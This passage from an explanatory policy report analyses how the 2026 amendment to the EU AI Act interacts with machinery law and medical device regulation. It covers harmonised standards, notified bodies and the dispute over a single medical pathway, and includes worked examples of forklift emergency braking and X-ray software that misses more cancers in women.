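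EN 18286 could become more useful once the delegated acts apply, but it will not fit easily into Annex III. That annex lists requirements for the design and construction of machines, whereas Article 17 of the AI Act concerns how a company is run. The Commission will have to either add an organisational duty to the annex or adapt Article 17 into something closer to a design requirement. The second option would make it less clear which parts of EN 18286 were still relevant.

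The machinery standardisation request also forbids harmonised standards that make conformity depend on management-system requirements, even by reference to another standard. Unless the Commission changes this rule, the machinery committees cannot write their own replacement for EN 18286.

It is also unclear when the temporary rule ends. A single cited standard on AI in robots might end it for every machine and every subject, or only for the requirements that the standard covers. The second reading makes more sense, because the first would remove support that other manufacturers still needed. Under either reading, Article 20(10) does not exempt products in Part A of Annex I from assessment by a notified body.

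### The political deal

Parliament and Council agreed on the amendment on 7 May 2026, a week after a delay in the negotiations. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that the overlap between the AI Act and industrial product laws was a main focus of the final night of talks.

Germany had pushed hard to limit the Act's effect on industry. In April, Chancellor Friedrich Merz told German chief executives that he wanted, where possible, to "exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket". The deal only partly met that aim, because it moved the AI rules into sectoral law only for machinery. DIGITALEUROPE complained that medical device makers had been left out.

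Bracy's report of the deal mentions implementing acts for the overlap with other product laws, but the published amendment provides for delegated acts.

Recital 42 justifies the special treatment by "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector", but does not explain how machinery differs from lifts or pressure equipment. One possible reason is that the Machinery Regulation already had provisions on machine learning, which the Commission could build on. The German pressure suggests that industrial policy also played a part.

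### The trade unions' objection

Ståhl and Romani, writing on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), argue that the change leaves machinery without equivalent AI rules until the delegated act applies, possibly as late as August 2028. They accept that Article 20(10) offers some continuity, but point out that standards only explain how to meet a legal requirement. If the law does not require good training data, for instance, a standard on data cannot create that duty. They also consider the move unnecessary because the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork.

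EUROGIP points out that the essential health and safety requirements in machinery law still apply in full, so a manufacturer whose AI fails to stop a dangerous machine cannot defend itself by saying that the delegated act is not ready. EUROGIP also says the change is meant to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but accepts that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

The unions are right about the limits of standards, but the move to Section B did not cause the gap that lasts until 2028. The AI Act's high-risk rules had not yet started to apply to products, and the same amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028 for Section A as well. If the Commission keeps to its deadline, machinery will get its new requirements no later than lifts or toys. Ståhl and Romani also exaggerate when they write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations,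 since it has rules on learning control systems and on records of their decisions.

Their stronger argument is that the move makes the requirements less certain. Under Section A, manufacturers and workers could already read the requirements that would apply in 2028. For machinery, those requirements now depend on a text that the Commission has not yet adopted.

### Example: emergency braking on a forklift truck

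Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift with an AI system that detects people and triggers the emergency brake. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise him, and the driver brakes just in time. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

In 2026 the truck falls under the old Directive 2006/42/EC, which requires safe control systems but has no rules specific to machine learning. Trucks that the manufacturer places on the market before 20 January 2027 can stay on sale after that date. The cutoff applies to each individual truck, not to the model, so a truck the manufacturer first supplies in February 2027 must comply with the new Regulation even if its design has not changed.

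From 20 January 2027, the treatment of the braking system depends on how it learns and how it reaches the market:

| Braking system | Check under the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|
| Keeps learning in use | Notified body, for the braking system only if it is built in |
| Frozen model, built in by the truck maker | Notified body on the broad reading of "self-evolving"; the truck maker's own assessment on the narrow reading |
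| Frozen model, sold separately as a device that detects people | Notified body on the broad reading; on the narrow reading, a notified body unless the maker fully applies harmonised standards covering all relevant requirements |

In every case, errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. If the system counts as self-evolving and has some autonomy, the manufacturer must also make it possible to record its safety decisions. These records would partly solve the problem in the example, but only a national authority can request the data, and only to check that the truck complies with the law. The Machinery Regulation would give the driver and the safety representative no right to see it.

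By late 2028, if the Commission meets its deadline, a truck maker with a high-risk braking system will also have to meet the new requirements in Annex III. These will probably include showing that the training images suit a real warehouse, where people may be crouching or partly hidden, and monitoring the system after sale. The maker may also have to report serious incidents, though the near miss in the example might not qualify because the AI Act's definition requires actual harm. EN 18286 could help with the quality management requirements, and other AI standards could help with data or accuracy if the Commission has cited them by then.

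The AI Act gives existing types and models of high-risk system a grace period, but this does not automatically extend to new requirements in machinery law. The delegated act will therefore have to specify whether trucks of an existing model can still be sold without changes.

On the narrow reading, a braking system that uses a frozen model and that the manufacturer builds into an ordinary forklift falls outside Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. It would then not be high-risk, and the new AI requirements would not apply to it, even though its purpose is to keep the forklift from hitting people.

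## Medical devices: two laws and two sets of standards at once

Medical devices stayed in Section A when machinery moved to Section B. They fall under either the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, or the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/746, which covers tests on samples such as blood. From 2 August 2028, a device with high-risk AI will have to comply with the AI Act as well as the MDR or IVDR, unless a proposal from December 2025 changes that first.

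### Which medical AI is high-risk

The MDR and IVDR sort devices into classes by risk, and the class largely determines whether a notified body must check a device before sale. The class also helps decide whether the AI is high-risk, because Article 6(1) of the AI Act depends on third-party assessment. Non-binding joint guidance by the MDCG (2025), a group of national medical device authorities, and the AI Board, its counterpart under the AI Act, sets out the result for each class. The European Commission published it on 19 June 2025 as MDCG 2025-6 and AIB 2025-1.

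| Device that is, or has as a safety component, an AI system | Notified body involved and AI high-risk? |
|---|---|
| MDR class I, ordinary | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or reusable surgical | Yes |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes |
| Products without a medical purpose in Annex XVI of the MDR | Yes |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile, and classes B, C and D | Yes |
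| Devices that a hospital makes for its own use under Article 5(5) | No |

Few AI medical devices sold by companies fall into the lowest risk class. Under rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if they could cause death. The law firm King & Spalding also puts most AI devices in class IIa or above under the MDR, or class B or above under the IVDR.

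The AI Act does not change a device's class, which depends on the device's medical purpose and the harm it could do to patients. A class IIa device with high-risk AI therefore remains class IIa. But the class is an input to the AI Act's high-risk test, so if a revision of the MDR moved some software down to ordinary class I, that software would stop being high-risk under Article 6(1) without any change to the AI Act.

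The guidance predates the 2026 amendment, which narrowed the definition of a safety component. The change matters little for diagnostic software, which is usually a medical device itself and so does not have to be a safety component. It matters more for AI built into a larger device. A function that only plans a scanner's maintenance would probably fall outside the new definition, as long as its failure could not endanger anyone.

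### Which device standards have legal effect

The Commission cited EN ISO 13485, on quality management, for the MDR in January 2022, and EN ISO 14971, on risk management, in May 2022. It had cited EN 62304, the European version of the software standard IEC 62304, under the older directives, but had not cited it for the MDR by the end of 2025. Manufacturers commonly follow EN 62304 anyway, because the MDR requires them to develop software according to the state of the art. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that the Commission more recently cited further device standards, including one on symbols, and gave manufacturers five years to adapt.

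These citations apply only under medical device law, so following EN ISO 14971 gives no presumption of conformity with Article 9 of the AI Act.

The international committees behind these standards do much of the drafting on machine learning in medicine. Their projects include ISO/TS 24971-2, on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning; IEC 63450, on testing devices that use machine learning; and IEC 63521, on evaluating the performance of those devices. ISO/TS 24971-2 is a technical specification, which cannot become a harmonised standard. The other two could provide medical test methods that JTC 21's general standards lack, but they would need European adoption and citation to give a presumption of conformity.

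### Quality management: EN ISO 13485 and EN 18286

The two standards share much of their content, such as procedures for design changes and suppliers. The MDCG and the draft of EN 18286 both encourage manufacturers to cover the two laws in one quality system.

The AI standard, EN 18286, adds procedures specific to the AI system. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which lists thirteen aspects of quality management, including a strategy for regulatory compliance and procedures for collecting, labelling and storing data. A manufacturer with an ISO 13485 system may have detailed controls for buying sensors but no procedure for buying labelled X-rays.

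An ISO 13485 audit checks whether the company can consistently supply devices that meet customer and regulatory requirements. EN 18286 is instead aimed at compliance with the AI Act, so an ISO 13485 certificate is useful but insufficient evidence that the company complies with Article 17 of that Act.

The two laws also define some roles differently. Under the MDR, a "user" is any healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device. The AI Act's "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. So a patient who uses a diagnostic app at home is a user but not a deployer, and a hospital is the deployer of a system whose users are its radiologists. A company that collects feedback after sale has to cover both groups.

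### Risk management: EN ISO 14971 and prEN 18228

Risk management follows a similar cycle under both laws. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and reduces the risks, judges the remaining risk and keeps checking after sale. As with machinery, the manufacturer starts with safer design and uses warnings last.

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. This definition of harm doesn't include interference with fundamental rights, but the one in the draft of EN 18286 does. A device that injures no one could therefore still cause harm under that draft, for example by giving one group of patients a worse service.

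The laws and standards also differ on when a risk is acceptable. ISO 14971 leaves the criteria to the manufacturer, within the limits of the law. The MDR requires risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. Article 9 of the AI Act also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but does not mention weighing it against benefits. A surgeon may accept a dangerous device because the alternative is worse, but it is harder to see how a benefit to most patients could justify discrimination against a few. prEN 18228, still a draft, will have to give companies a workable method for judging such risks.

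Human oversight can itself create a risk. The AI Act requires people to be able to intervene in a high-risk system or stop it. For highly autonomous surgical devices, however, the MDCG warns against allowing intervention in critical parts of an operation if this would leave the patient at risk. Manufacturers of these devices therefore have to assess whether a stop button could be a hazard.

### Software, data and robustness

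IEC 62304 describes how to plan, design, test, release and maintain medical software. It has three safety classes, A to C, based on how serious an injury the software could contribute to, and requires more detailed work for the higher classes. These safety classes are separate from the MDR's device classes.

IEC 62304 dates from 2006, was amended in 2015, and suits software that engineers write line by line. They can trace a requirement to a piece of code and then to a test. A trained model gets its behaviour from data, so it may miss a tumour even though no line of code is faulty. The standard still helps with version control, bug fixes and the ordinary software around the model, but it has no rules on training data.

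JTC 21 has no single counterpart to it. The relevant requirements are spread over JTC 21's drafts on datasets, bias, logging, accuracy and robustness. Life-cycle management is not one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request, although the international standard ISO/IEC 5338 describes life-cycle processes for AI.

The laws' data requirements overlap only in part. The MDR and IVDR require robust clinical data that represent the device's intended use, mainly to evaluate the device. Article 10 of the AI Act also covers the data used to develop the model. It requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act's "testing data" are used for an independent check before sale, so they are closer than its "validation data" to what a device engineer would call validation.

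To pass an accuracy test, an AI model has to be right often enough across many patients, whereas a conventional software test usually has one correct result. The AI Act requires manufacturers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance. Clinical evaluation under the MDR often uses similar statistics, so one well-designed study can serve both laws if it also examines robustness, such as whether the model still works on images from a different scanner.

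Manufacturers of medical devices cannot use the cybersecurity shortcut in Article 42(3) of the AI Act, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to their devices. They will have to show separately that they have dealt with attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with the training data.

### One assessment under two laws

The notified body checks whether the device meets the AI Act's requirements as part of the MDR or IVDR procedure, using a single technical file. This file covers the model's design, the origin of the data, the performance metrics and the logging functions, as well as the usual device description, risk file and clinical evidence. Smaller companies can use a simplified form for the AI part, which notified bodies must accept.

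The notified body also audits the quality system. The European Union clarified in its 2026 amendment that this audit must cover Article 17 and that Annex VII's rules on continuing surveillance apply. Annex VII also gives the notified body access to the training, validation and testing data where it needs them. If the manufacturer's tests are not convincing, the notified body must run its own. It can ask for access to the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed.

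For many devices in classes IIa and IIb, the MDR lets notified bodies review a representative sample of files before sale rather than every file. The MDCG confirms that the same sampling rules apply to high-risk AI. A manufacturer with several similar image-reading products could therefore receive a certificate without a detailed check of each model's data. This saves work, but two models in the same device category can have very different weaknesses if they were trained on data from different patients.

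Updates need separate checks under the AI Act and the MDR. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance software, points out that a "substantial modification" under the AI Act is not automatically a significant change under the MDR. A model that continues to learn can change without a new AI Act assessment if the manufacturer described the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them.

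Medical devices with high-risk AI already need assessment by a notified body, so missing AI standards do not create that requirement, although they can for some other products. But without cited standards, the manufacturer and the notified body have to agree case by case on whether the data is good enough and the accuracy sufficient.

### Which notified bodies may check the AI

A notified body for medical devices also needs a designation under the AI Act. Article 28(8), added in 2026, allows a single application and a unified assessment for both laws, with the authorities cooperating on the review, but only if the product law sets up such a procedure. The amendment names the MDR and IVDR as examples of laws this could apply to, but it did not add the procedure to them.

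Two other simplifications do not depend on the product law. A body designated under several Section A laws, such as the MDR and IVDR, has to apply only once for designation under the AI Act, and it can reuse documents and certificates from its existing designations. New codes in Annex XIV specify which products and AI technologies a designation covers, so approval for medical devices does not automatically imply competence in every kind of AI.

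Until they are designated, existing notified bodies can rely on interim powers under Article 43(3) of the AI Act if an authority has already checked them, as part of their current notification, against four paragraphs of Article 31. These paragraphs cover independence, impartiality, staff competence and participation in coordination between notified bodies. Expertise in conventional medical software may not be enough, because Article 31(10) requires staff who know the relevant types of AI and data.

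These bodies must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. Recital 18 describes their interim powers as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so they would end around the same date, about six months before the high-risk rules apply to devices. Article 43(3), which is binding, sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the powers. It therefore supports letting a body continue while its application is pending, but the recital leaves some doubt. A body that waits until January 2028 to apply risks not being designated by August, when demand for assessments will be high.

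### Example: X-ray software that misses more cancers in women

Suppose a company develops software that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays. Most of its data come from a military hospital that treats far more men than women. The test set contains 1,000 patients with cancer, 900 men and 100 women. The software misses the cancer in 45 of the men (5%) and 20 of the women (20%).

Overall it finds 93.5% of the cancers, which is above the company's target of 90%. But in a hospital where half of the cancer patients are women, it would find only 87.5%. A small test set would also make the results less certain. If the company had tested it on only 20 women with cancer and it had missed four of them, its true miss rate for women could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42%.

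Under ISO 14971, the hazard is a false negative. A doctor relies on the result and sends the patient home, the cancer grows, and treatment starts too late. To estimate the risk, the company can multiply the probability of a missed cancer by the probability that the miss leads to harm. If 1% of the patients scanned have lung cancer and half of the misses cause serious harm, 2.5 of every 10,000 men scanned and 10 of every 10,000 women would be seriously harmed. A single average for all patients would hide this difference between men and women.

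The company could retrain the model with more images of women or make it flag suspicious images of women more readily, though this would cause more false alarms. It could also warn doctors about the weakness. If the software only gives a second opinion, it may still find cancers in women that doctors overlooked, so the company could argue that the benefits outweigh the risk and that a clear warning is enough.

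The AI Act requires further entries in the same file. Under Article 10, the company must record that women are underrepresented in the data, examine the resulting bias and take steps to reduce it. Under Article 13, the instructions should report performance for women separately where appropriate. The company must also treat the gap in the risk file as a possible violation of the rights to equality and non-discrimination, as well as a clinical harm.

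The Act sets no maximum difference between groups, so the software doesn't automatically fail because of a gap of 15 percentage points. But if the notified body finds that the training data don't meet Article 10, Annex VII requires the company to retrain the model before it applies for a new assessment. A warning label would not solve the problem with the data. The company could instead restrict the software to men, which would make the data more representative of the intended patients but leave women without the tool.

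If the software performed worse for an ethnic group, the company might need data on patients' ethnicity to find the problem. Article 4a, added in 2026, allows the company to process such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.

### The dispute over a single medical pathway

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the MDR and IVDR, COM(2025) 1023. *Medical devices*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), reports that an evaluation had found that the current rules caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. Among many other changes, the proposal would move both laws from Section A to Section B of the AI Act.

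Article 6(1) would still classify the AI in medical devices as high-risk, but the requirements for data, oversight and accuracy would no longer apply directly. The trade publication Medical Device Network describes this less precisely as taking medical devices out of the high-risk category.

MedTech Europe, the industry's main European association, supports a single pathway under medical device law. It argues that the MDR and IVDR already demand clinical evidence, risk management and independent checks, so a second layer of rules would duplicate work and delay new devices. The law firm Hogan Lovells also expects double compliance to cause complexity and slow market access (*EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*). The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an EU advisory body, voted 191 to none, with four abstentions, to welcome the proposal's aim of simplifying the device rules.

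Opponents want the AI Act to keep applying directly. In March, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued against a similar plan in Parliament's amendments to the Digital Omnibus, which would have moved all Section A laws to Section B. The organisation warned that medical AI would keep its high-risk label without meaningful high-risk obligations. That plan failed, but the objection applies equally to the December proposal.

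The industry's argument is strongest for quality and risk management, where the two laws require much of the same evidence. It is weaker for training data, bias and logging. The MDCG acknowledges that the MDR and IVDR do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. In the X-ray example, a thorough clinical evaluation might well reveal the gap between men and women, but medical device law alone would give the notified body less explicit grounds to demand better training data. A move to Section B would be easier to defend if it came with a duty to add requirements on training data, bias and logging to medical device law by a fixed date, as the 2026 amendment did for machinery.

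After the political deal in May 2026, the law firm Taylor Wessing said the question of whether medical devices fall under the high-risk rules was settled. That is true under the law in force, but the December proposal could reopen the question. The proposal had reached the progress report stage in the Council by 5 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Κανονισμός για την απλούστευση των κανόνων για τα ιατροτεχνολογικά προϊόντα* (2026).

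Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that Parliament's public health committee has since adopted its position. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* says the committee's text largely keeps the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, criticised the vote and warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but its criticism suggests that the committee kept at least some of the AI exemptions. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, published on 25 November 2026, reported that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and Council still have to agree on a final text.

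Until they do, manufacturers have to prepare for the AI Act to apply in full from August 2028. If the move to Section B is adopted, JTC 21's standards will no longer give medical devices a presumption of conformity with directly applicable AI requirements, and the medical committees' own work on machine learning will become more important.
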